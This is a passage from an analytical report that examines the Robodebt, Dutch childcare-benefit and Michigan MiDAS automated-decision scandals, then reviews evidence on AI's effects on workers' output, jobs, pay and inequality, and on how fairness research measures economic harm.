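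Carney puts the cost of the scheme at A$2.4 billion. About A$1.75 billion of this was never owed to the government, which had to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. The rest is mainly compensation and legal and administrative costs. The government had expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The official breakdown of the people affected covers age, sex and type of payment, but not income. Whiteford reports that nearly 60 percent of the reviews that led to a debt between 2016 and 2019 involved people under 35, who made up 39 percent of benefit recipients. People on the youth payment accounted for 28 percent of these reviews and about 13 percent of recipients. The benefits were means-tested, so these people had been on low incomes when they claimed. But 52 percent of the reviews concerned people no longer receiving any payment,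 and some of them may have been earning a good wage by the time they were notified.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

According to a summary of Ossewaarde's *How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied* (2026), an AI tool falsely accused thousands of parents in the Dutch scandal. This conflates the machine-learning model that helped choose whom to check with the repayment rules that determined what happened to the families afterwards.

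The Dutch state covers part of working parents' childcare costs. The tax authority pays this allowance in advance and checks later that parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to give new applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Officials also chose families to investigate without using the model, for instance everyone who used a childminding agency that officials suspected of fraud.

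Parents under investigation had to produce contracts, invoices and proof that they had paid their own share of the fees. If they could not account for all of it, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, of which the allowance covered €10,500, and the parents could prove only €1,200 of their €1,500 share. The authority could demand all €10,500 because of the missing €300. A claim in proportion to the unproven costs would have been about €260. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The authority also labelled many parents' conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent, which stopped them from repaying in affordable instalments.

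The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. One of the model's risk indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also used nationality when searching for organised fraud, and the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted. The regulator later fined it €2.75 million. These findings establish that the tax authority discriminated in how it chose families to investigate, but they don't show how many families faced or avoided an investigation because of the nationality indicator.

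By the end of 2025, the agency handling compensation had assessed more than 69,000 applications, according to the Dutch government. Everyone it recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000. Ministers told the Dutch senate that about 60 percent of recognised victims received exactly this minimum and that the average was about €40,400 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The other 40 percent therefore averaged about €56,000. Total payments of just over €1.7 billion imply roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

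These payments are a poor measure of what families lost, since the minimum is the same for a parent who repaid €2,000 and one who repaid €25,000. Senators asked how often compensation exceeded the actual damage, and the ministers answered with the payment figures, which don't show what each family lost. Some families also received much more than the average. The state has written off debts to public bodies and paid arrears to private creditors for nearly all the parents with problem debts from the time of the scandal. A family that used every scheme except the one for additional damages received about €117,500 on average in money and support, according to another Dutch government document. Another 286 parents applied for additional damages in April and May 2026.

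The compensation figures do not show victims' incomes, but the allowance covers a larger share of childcare fees for parents who earn less. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a poorer family therefore had to repay more than a richer family with the same childcare bill, and had less money to do so.

### MiDAS and the 93 percent error rate

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The software compared unemployment claims with employers' wage reports. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant questions and could treat an unsatisfactory or missing answer as fraud. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that nobody double-checked these conclusions and that the system automatically added large penalties. The state then collected the money by seizing wages and other assets.

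MiDAS also examined old claims, some from as early as 2007, so people could face questions about jobs they had left years earlier. As with Robodebt, claimants had to prove that they had done nothing wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, which left them unable to appeal in time.

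The 93 percent error rate often reported for MiDAS comes from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged by August 2015. The agency reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It then turned to cases in which its staff had played some part, and State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results up to May 2017.

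| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Both together | 36,881 | 27,837 | 75% |

The 93 percent is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all unemployment claims that MiDAS got wrong. Most claims never led to an accusation. A reversal means only that the person had not committed fraud, and some of these people may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

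In 72 percent of the reversals in the group with staff involvement, the agency had averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. Michigan had made much the same mistake as Australia, and staff did not stop it. With averaging, someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned money in every week, including those spent on unemployment benefits.

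Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the completed review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people and reversed 85 percent of the accusations, and that the state planned to refund US$20.8 million. If the 85 percent applied to all the cases, about 80 percent of those outside the first group must have been wrong, far more than the 47.5 percent the agency had reported three months earlier. The 85 percent may therefore apply only to cases the computer decided alone.

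Refunds did not cover everything people had lost. Bridge Michigan describes a woman who declared bankruptcy and an electrician who was told just before Christmas that he owed US$13,000. A court approved a further US$20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the settlement covered only people whose pay or other assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015.

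The published results of the reviews include figures for cases, people and refunds, but not for incomes. Unemployment insurance covers people at many wage levels, so the accused were not necessarily poor before they lost their jobs. But they had all been out of work, and a demand for thousands of dollars is hardest to meet soon after a period of unemployment.

### Was automation or policy to blame?

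The best argument against the software is the scale it made possible. Whiteford reports that Australia's benefits agency made 20,000 debt interventions in the 2015–16 financial year and nearly 800,000 the following year. At the earlier pace, the agency would have needed more than 20 years to reach 433,000 people, even if every intervention had led to a debt. Some of the people affected would probably have won in court well before then.

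Whiteford nevertheless blames the policy. He argues that Robodebt differed from most failed government projects because officials carried it out much as designed, and the design was unlawful from the start. In the worked example, a clerk averaging the income by hand would also have found a debt of A$5,200, while the same software would have found none if given actual fortnightly earnings. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, go further and call the bureaucratic process malign, meant directly or indirectly to harm and stigmatise people on benefits.

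Carney thinks it is "a stretch" to call Robodebt automated decision-making, because it did little more than remove human investigation from an existing data-matching process. As a tribunal member in 2017, he ruled five times that the government could not enforce debts based only on annual income, and the government did not renew his appointment.

But removing those investigators mattered a great deal. Amato's debt shrank to A$1.48 when somebody used the old method of asking her employers. The software did not require the department to stop asking. An Australian Senate committee concluded that the department could start so many more investigations because it had passed the checking on to claimants. The savings that made mass debt collection possible therefore came partly from automation and partly from unpaid work by the people the department accused.

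The Michigan figures suggest that human involvement was not enough to prevent errors, since nearly half the findings that staff had touched were wrong. That was about half the error rate of findings made without staff, but the difference may be because staff and software handled different kinds of case.

In the Netherlands, the risk model influenced which families the authority investigated, and the repayment rule determined how much they lost. If the authority had picked the same number of families by lottery, it could still have ruined many of them over a missing receipt, but foreign nationals would not have faced a greater risk because of their nationality. The model therefore matters most for explaining the inequality between groups.

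Budget targets gave governments a reason not to look closely at these systems. The royal commission's report, which Beach quotes, describes how the Australian scheme got through cabinet. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers the law would need to change. By March, the proposal for cabinet said no change was necessary, did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025) describes how senior officials later cast doubt on legal advice and sidelined colleagues who raised concerns.

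Two years before Michigan introduced its MiDAS software, a state law restricted who could get unemployment benefits. Bridge Michigan reports that the share of jobless people who qualified fell from 40 percent to 27 percent by 2019. The software alone can't explain this fall, because the stricter law would have reduced the share anyway.

Appeals should have stopped all three systems sooner. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income. When another former student challenged a debt of more than A$3,700 in the Federal Court, the government dropped the debt before a judge could rule on the method. In Michigan, poor notice kept people from appealing. Dutch parents could appeal, but the courts upheld the ruinous rule for years.

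The evidence from these cases favours Whiteford's explanation of why the decisions were wrong, while automation explains how so many people received them before anyone stopped the errors. The two causes multiply each other, so assigning each a percentage of the blame makes little sense. A government that corrects the rule but keeps the fast system remains exposed to its next bad rule, and one that only adds staff may still get a result like Michigan's 47.5 percent.

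The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, most about how government works rather than software. It recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended publishing important tribunal decisions on benefits and the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Carney finds that people can now challenge individual errors more easily, but that the reforms do little to prevent another mass failure. He also points out that Robodebt ended only because it was illegal. A future scheme with an equally serious but lawful mathematical error might be much harder to stop.

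### How common such failures are

These inquiries explain in detail how three systems failed, but they don't show how often such systems fail, because governments don't hold royal commissions into data-matching programs that work. Small failures also escape attention. Amsterdam dropped its welfare fraud model after a pilot, before it could cause a scandal, and many Australians paid their false debts without complaint.

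*Australian Social Services Scandals* (2025), a lecture by Carney, describes other scandals in Australia, including one over sanctions on jobseekers. They show that Robodebt was not an isolated failure of the country's social services, but they don't show how often automated systems cause such harm, because that also requires counting the systems that caused none. To estimate the rate, an auditor would need to draw a random sample from a complete list of automated systems, including those nobody had complained about. The royal commission recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to Carney, the current rules would still allow a government to keep the workings of a future scheme secret.

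## Effects on workers' output, jobs and pay

AI tools affect how much a worker gets done and how many workers an employer needs. Experiments and staggered rollouts give the clearest evidence on output. Payroll and government records show what has happened to jobs and pay, but they show less clearly whether AI was the cause.

### Who gets more done

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as they received an AI assistant. Agents got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers also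 found evidence that the tool helped agents learn and made their English more fluent.

Suppose a new agent resolves 2 issues an hour and a veteran resolves 3. If an AI tool raises the new agent's output by 30 percent and the veteran's by 2 percent, the veteran's lead falls from 50 percent to 18 percent.

Chen (2025), in *Shaping the Future of Work*, describes a laboratory experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent, with larger gains for weaker writers. She lists similar results from software engineering, consulting, advertising and legal analysis, but also settings in which AI helped the strongest performers most, including debating competitions, investment decisions and small businesses in Kenya.

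In a field experiment in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs access to a business adviser built on GPT-4. The published version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The evidence that the effects differed between the two groups is stronger than the evidence that strong performers gained.

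If one owner makes 200 a week and another makes 100, changes of that size would leave them with 230 and 90. The stronger business would go from earning twice as much as the weaker one to earning about two and a half times as much. Because owners keep the profit, a wider gap in performance also widens the gap in their incomes.

Weak and strong performers asked the assistant similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. This problem didn't arise in customer support, perhaps partly because an agent can often see at once that a suggestion doesn't fit the caller's problem, whereas a shopkeeper may need months to learn that a price cut was a mistake.

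*AI and jobs*, a review of the research by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), finds some support for this. It calls a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it needs, the ambiguity of its goal, its dependence on other tasks, and its need for context. On simple tasks, novices tend to gain most from language models. On complex tasks, some studies find larger gains for weaker workers and others for stronger ones. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple tasks, so the literature probably overstates how equalising AI would be across all jobs.

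Even on simple tasks, some of the narrowing may have little to do with skill. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that novices sometimes submit the AI's answer unchanged. Two people who submit the same text will get similar marks, but an employer might then question whether it needs both workers.

### From output to pay

When a new support agent on an hourly wage resolves more issues, the employer gains first. The agent gains only if the employer raises pay or a rival offers more. The employer might also hire fewer people, since 87 agents who are each 15 percent more productive can handle the same number of calls as 100 did before. Output, and perhaps pay, may be more equal among the 87 than before, but 13 fewer people have the job.

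Pay also depends on which part of a job AI takes over. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that wages can rise when AI handles less skilled tasks and demand for specialists grows, but can fall when AI makes expert skills available to more people. If a bookkeeper's software enters the invoices and leaves her the disputes with the tax office, fewer people can do the remaining work, so she may earn more. If it handles the disputes and leaves her the invoices, many more people could replace her, so she may earn less.

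In the second case, the pay gap narrows because experienced workers earn less. That opens the job to people who couldn't have got it before, which benefits them, but it doesn't raise everyone's pay to the level of the best paid.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data, now updated to June 2026, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or assist.

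They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

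shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

Occupations exposed to AI employ 19 percent fewer young people than they would if those jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent, rather than 19 percent, because exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of this age group at the start and growth elsewhere offset most of the decline. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11 percent. The payroll records can't show whether a graduate who missed out on an office job found one at another firm, took a job she liked less or stayed in education.

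Employers mostly hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. They did not dismiss more of them, and the rate at which young workers left these jobs fell, so layoff counts would miss most of the change. Base pay grew at much the same rate in more and less exposed jobs, but the records leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which are largest in the most exposed, highly paid occupations.

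Workers whose occupation shrinks can suffer a lasting loss of earnings, but the average loss may be moderate. Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, found that people whose occupation shrank by at least 25 percent earned about 5 percent less in total over the years studied, even though they worked in slightly more quarters. The study isn't about AI, and it followed people who were already established in their occupation. Someone who never gets a first job could lose more or less.

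### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and the American economy changed in several other ways around the time ChatGPT came out. The researchers checked some of these other possible explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The figures below are for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms ADP has followed since 2018.

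| What the comparison holds constant | Job growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the industries hurt most by high rates include construction, where AI exposure is low. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it might miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office-based industries.

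A second explanation, that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake, is only partly right. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and by late 2022 the two groups were back where they had been before the pandemic. If overhiring alone were responsible, the fall should have stopped then, but it continued for another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms, where the hiring boom was most notorious, makes little difference.

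Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. Holding it constant halves the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. The smaller figure is the better estimate if young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But graduate jobs may be shrinking because AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. In that case, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right.

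One pattern does suggest that AI is a cause. The researchers used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations in which people mostly hand it whole tasks from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Only handing over whole tasks was associated with falling employment among young workers, and the association weakened steadily with age. High interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

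It is also unclear how far the figures apply to the whole country. ADP's firms are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) but disagree on education, health and public administration. The difference may come partly from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey and partly from some young people finding similar work at employers outside the ADP sample.

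In a summary of the August revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers add that their estimates comparing jobs within the same firm have become more sensitive to technical choices. They say no single study, including theirs, is definitive. They also cite other 2026 work, including Tucker's analysis of US government records, which shows a consistent pattern by age and industry, and a study by Frank and colleagues, which found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

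### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

The American study has data on which occupations AI could affect, but not on which firms use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have data on firms' use of AI in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of hours and earnings up to December 2024.

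Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar people in the same occupation who didn't use chatbots and whose employers didn't encourage it. Other users earned about 4 percent more than that comparison group. Monthly records show that both groups of users already earned more before chatbots existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, the method behind the Indiana welfare estimates, to test whether the gap had changed since November 2022.

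The estimates rule out an average effect of chatbots on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent in either direction. The result is the same for daily users and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. Workers' answers match the records, as 97.7 percent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking AI output or writing rules for using AI. Output rose in this case, but pay did not. This may be because workers accept the same pay for easier or more interesting work, or because they overestimate the time they save.

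The study also looked at early-career jobs, which have declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, much as they have in the United States. However, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, about 43 percent of the total, did not cut their share of early-career workers more than other workplaces did. Even if each had made the largest cut that the margin of error allows, a third of a percentage point, the overall share of early-career workers would have fallen by 0.14 points, compared with an actual fall of about 0.6 points. On this evidence, firms' own use of chatbots accounts for less than a quarter of the decline, and possibly none of it.

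### Whether the American and Danish results conflict

Both studies find fewer young people in exposed occupations, little difference in pay growth and no large loss of jobs overall, so they agree on more than their reputations suggest. Their apparent disagreement about the cause may come from their different comparisons, since a single cause can show up in one and not in the other.

In the invented figures below, half of the young workers in exposed occupations are at firms that use AI, and half are at firms that don't. Employment in less exposed occupations stays the same.

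| What happens | Young staff at firms using AI | Young staff at other firms | Danish comparison (users minus non-users) | American comparison (exposed minus less exposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI hire fewer juniors | −20% | 0% | −20 points | −10 points |
| All firms hold back on juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon | −10% | −10% | 0 | −10 points |
| Demand for office work falls for some other reason | −10% | −10% | 0 | −10 points |

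The American comparison would look the same in all three cases, so it can't identify the cause by itself. The Danish result is strong evidence against the first case but can't distinguish the second from the third. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI and the state of the wider economy as possible explanations. If a manager leaves a junior post empty because of what she has read about AI, an applicant loses the chance of that job even if the firm never buys the software.

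Timing also matters, because the Danish records stop in December 2024 and AI tools have become far more capable since then. The American gap has grown by 4 points since July 2025, a period the Danish study doesn't cover. But timing doesn't fully explain the puzzle, because junior jobs in Denmark had already declined by the end of 2024, with no visible difference between firms that used chatbots and firms that didn't.

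It is reasonably well established that young people have found it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. How much of this is due to AI has not been established, but the evidence that AI plays a part is stronger for 2026 than for 2024.

### Offices and factories in Brazil

Both of those studies look mainly for harm in offices, because the usual measures of AI exposure score office jobs highest. De Souza (2025), *AI in the Office and the Factory*, a working paper revised in June 2026, uses Brazil's official software registry to cover a wider range of work. Brazilian firms register their programs to prove ownership, and each entry describes the program's purpose. About 48 percent of the registered AI software targets clerical work, and 44 percent targets production in factories, farms, construction and similar settings.

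De Souza measured each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with descriptions of the software. To estimate cause and effect, he used changes in AI that came from programming languages and had nothing to do with the Brazilian job market. Software for a given task is cheaper to write when its programming language has plenty of guides and ready-made code, much of which comes from the United States. De Souza gives the example of COBOL, an old language that banks still use. As COBOL declined and the statistical language R became popular, AI for data analysis became cheaper to develop relative to AI for banking, regardless of the demand for bank tellers in Brazil.

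This method assumes that American programming resources affect Brazilian jobs only through AI. De Souza's checks support that assumption. The measure doesn't predict changes in employment before the AI boom of the 2010s, and programming resources in Russian or Japanese, which few Brazilian developers could read, don't predict Brazilian AI.

When exposure rises by one standard deviation, overall employment rises by about 2 percent. Employment in production occupations rises by about 5 percent, with the gains going mainly to young, less educated and less experienced workers. Employment in administrative occupations falls by about 5 percent, and as in the United States, the losses fall mainly on young people who process data.

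The difference seems to lie in what people do with information. Software that warns of machine breakdowns makes an operator more useful, because she can act on the warning without years of experience. The same software may also plan maintenance and track spare parts, which used to be a clerk's job.

AI also reduced wage inequality. Within occupations, the ratio of high to low wages (the 90th and 10th percentiles) fell by about 2 percent. Part of this came from hiring more low-skilled workers, and in the 2025 results part came from lower wages near the top. Some workers can still lose a lot even as measured inequality falls, because the clerks who lose their jobs may not be the people hired in factories. De Souza suggests retraining and insurance against lost wages to help people move from clerical to factory work.

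Repeating the analysis with the standard exposure measures generally turned the estimated effect on employment negative, because those measures overstate exposure for office jobs and understate it for production jobs. Studies that rely on them could miss gains elsewhere. However, much of the Brazilian software predates chatbots, and a country with fewer factory jobs might not see the same balance of gains and losses.

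*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (July 2026) presents a more pessimistic model of developing countries. It predicts that as AI gets cheaper, formal employment will shrink and more people will take informal work, which usually comes with less protection. These effects are simulated, not measured. The model also uses de Souza's research as a benchmark for formal job losses, although he estimates that AI increased employment overall.

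### Who uses AI, and whose job it reaches

If AI does start to raise pay, the workers who use it will benefit first. In Denmark, workers who use chatbots already earned more than similar colleagues before chatbots existed. Employers can change who uses the tools. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one at work and 7 percent did so daily. Where employers encouraged their use, provided their own chatbot and offered training, the figures were 93 and 28 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that these measures also narrowed the gaps in use between demographic groups.

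Danish chatbot users who changed occupation after chatbots arrived saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. They tended to move into better-paid work in which chatbots are more useful, and AI may have helped them do jobs they lacked the experience for. But people often change jobs because they have a better offer, so the 12 points can't all be due to AI. There were also too few of these people to change the average.

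Exposure to AI also differs by gender. In high-income countries, 8.5 percent of women's jobs are highly exposed, compared with 3.9 percent of men's, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. In the American payroll data, women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and employment has fallen more steeply for young women than for young men. Women also hold more of the exposed office jobs that are declining. Whether greater exposure will leave women worse off in the long run depends on whether AI replaces them or makes them more productive.

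About 5.5 percent of jobs in rich countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4 percent in poor ones. Workers in poor countries therefore have less to fear from AI in the short run, but also less to gain. Use of AI follows income less closely. The Rio Times' *Brazil Workers Use AI More Than Any Country on Earth* reports a survey by the consultancy PwC in which 71 percent of Brazilian workers had used AI in the past year, compared with 54 percent across 48 countries. In Brazil, 26 percent used generative AI daily, compared with 14 percent across all the countries. These figures are self-reported, and a national average doesn't show how use differs between a São Paulo bank and a farm in the north-east.

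### Pay set by algorithm

On ride-hailing platforms, software sets drivers' pay for each trip. In 2023 the law professor Veena Dubal coined the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for systems that pay workers different amounts for the same work. Dubal argues that drivers can't predict how much they will earn in an hour, or find out why a colleague earns more, when a company keeps changing its pay formula and uses detailed data on demand, location and each worker's behaviour. In the United States, the practice may break antitrust law.

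Varying pay does not by itself prove Dubal's charge, because a platform that pays every driver more on a rainy Friday night treats them all alike. The concern is stronger when two drivers on the same street at the same moment get different offers, especially if the software predicts that one of them will accept less. The platform could then hold down pay for the drivers who most need the next fare.

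Drivers' own trip records can show part of this if they include waiting time and what passengers paid. A hypothetical example is a driver before and after a platform changes its formula.

| In 10 hours online | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 20 | 18 |
| Pay per trip | $10.00 | $10.50 |
| Pay per hour | $20.00 | $18.90 |
| Total passengers paid | $250 | $290 |
| Share kept by the platform | 20% | 35% |

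The platform could truthfully announce a 5 percent rise in pay per trip while the driver earns less per hour and passengers pay more. Records like these show how each fare is split, but not whether the platform made different offers to different people for the same trip. To find out, researchers would need to compare many drivers at the same place and time, including the offers they turned down, or get the data from the platform.

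### Wages, profits and wealth

AI could also move income from workers as a whole to the owners of companies and machines. Economists track this with labour's share of national income, the part paid to workers as wages and other compensation. In the simple task model, automation lowers that share directly.

A fall in labour's share of national income is not in itself evidence of AI's effects. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the share has been declining across advanced economies since the 1980s, long before language models existed. The share can also fall while workers gain. If national income rises from 100 to 104 and pay rises from 50 to 51, labour's share drops from 50 to about 49 percent, although workers earn 2 percent more. Profits from an investment boom could produce those figures in 2026 without AI having replaced anyone. To attribute a fall to AI, researchers would have to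 show that it was larger in the industries or countries that used AI more, and that labour's share there wasn't already following a different trend.

Wage inequality could fall while wealth inequality grows. Suppose AI does much of a lawyer's work and her salary drops from 200 to 170, while a cleaner still earns 40. The lawyer used to earn five times as much as the cleaner and now earns 4.25 times as much. But the lawyer also owns shares, which the cleaner does not, and AI raises the income from those shares from 50 to 100. Her total income rises from 250 to 270, and if she saves the extra 20, the gap between her wealth and the cleaner's grows each year.

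This prediction rests on assumptions, and it reverses if AI makes lawyers more productive instead of replacing part of their work, or if the profits go to customers as lower prices. De Souza's results from Brazil fit the first half of the prediction, since wages near the top fell. We can't test the second half with his wage records, because they don't show who owns the companies.

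## Does research measure economic effects or only test claims about systems?

De Souza's wage records don't measure wealth, but research on software that judges people often stops before measuring any economic effect. Suppose a vendor advertises a résumé screen as unbiased, and a researcher submits 10,000 résumés and finds that women score 2 points lower than men with identical résumés. The vendor's claim is false, but the researcher never saw an employer use the scores, so nobody knows whether any woman lost a job or a month's pay. Critics argue that too much research stops at testing such claims.

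The complaint is about as old as the field. In 2016 the AI researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker called for a discipline that "measures and assesses the social and economic effects of current AI systems". Boing Boing's *We need a new science of measurement* quotes their warning that institutions were adopting AI before anyone had rigorously studied its accuracy or its effects. The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan have since gone further and argued that the usual tests of fairness measure the wrong thing.

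### What reviewers have counted

Several reviews have counted what researchers study, but none of those below counted how many studies measured anyone's income.

*A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) analyses 310 articles and describes most research on algorithmic fairness as treating fairness as a technical problem. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) covers 526 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences between 2018 and 2021. Forty percent of them do not mention any effect of algorithms on people, though that share fell from 61 percent in 2018 to 29 percent in 2021. When papers named affected groups, 102 referred to race, 89 to gender and only eight to socioeconomic status.

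*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) provides the count closest to the criticism, based on 341 academic papers on auditing AI. The largest group consists of audits of particular products, which mainly diagnose failures, errors and disparities. However, the search covered computing conferences and left out economics, sociology and general journals such as *Science*, so it could not have found the study of hospital software by Obermeyer and colleagues or most of economists' work on loans, benefits and wages.

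A similar problem affects *Politics by Automatic Means?* (Cole, Cant and colleagues, 2022). Its search for "AI ethics" and "work" found 309 social-science publications, of which only 58 discussed the ethics of AI in employment. The search could have missed studies by labour economists who measure wages, because they may not use the phrase "AI ethics".

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing AI models, and 248 later sources. They looked for seven kinds of social impact, including bias and privacy, but excluded inequality because it depends on how organisations use a model. This limit is sensible for comparing models before anyone uses them, but it means a developer could cover all seven topics thoroughly without examining who gains or loses money.

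These counts support the claim that most research on algorithmic fairness is technical, but not the broader claim that most research on automated decisions ignores economic effects.

### Kasy's argument about profit

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness protect the interests of whoever makes the decision. The argument starts with an employer who knows some features of each applicant, X, such as qualifications and past jobs. From these the employer predicts how much the applicant would add to the business, m(X). If the wage is w, the employer makes the most money by hiring everyone for whom

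m(X) > w

A common test for discrimination, building on Gary Becker's work, checks whether the people an employer hires from each group perform equally well. Coots and colleagues used a version of it on the online lender. Kasy objects that the test checks for lost profit, so an employer that makes money by turning away people who were already worse off will pass.

Kasy extends the point to tests that compare error rates. An employer that predicted perfectly would pass these tests because its error rates would be zero in every group, even if it hired almost nobody from a poor one. An employer therefore comes closer to passing them as its profits approach their maximum.

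That result is much weaker at realistic levels of accuracy. Suppose 1,000 applicants include 100 good workers from a minority and 400 from the majority. An employer that gets 90 percent of its decisions right could make all 100 of its mistakes by rejecting the good minority workers. An error-rate test would reveal this. Kasy accepts that poor measures of productivity, unrepresentative records and small samples can keep employers from reaching the ideal.

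The four-fifths rule is an exception to the argument because it compares groups' selection rates regardless of who is productive. But employers can defend a gap in those rates by showing business necessity, which makes productivity relevant again.

Kasy's alternative is to ask what a decision does to the people it concerns. Let D be 1 if the employer hires someone and 0 if not. Let Y1 be that person's wellbeing if hired, and Y0 their wellbeing if not. What they actually experience is

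Y = D·Y1 + (1−D)·Y0

Changing the decision rule changes who gets Y1, so the researcher can compare how wellbeing is distributed under each rule, both between groups and within them.

### A promotion that passes the test

Kasy illustrates the difference with a hypothetical company that uses an algorithm to choose whom to promote. The employees' names come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study. The algorithm predicts that Lakisha is more likely to have children and that Jamal is more likely to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours, so the company promotes Emily and Greg instead. An economist testifies that the system is not discriminatory because it maximises profit as intended.

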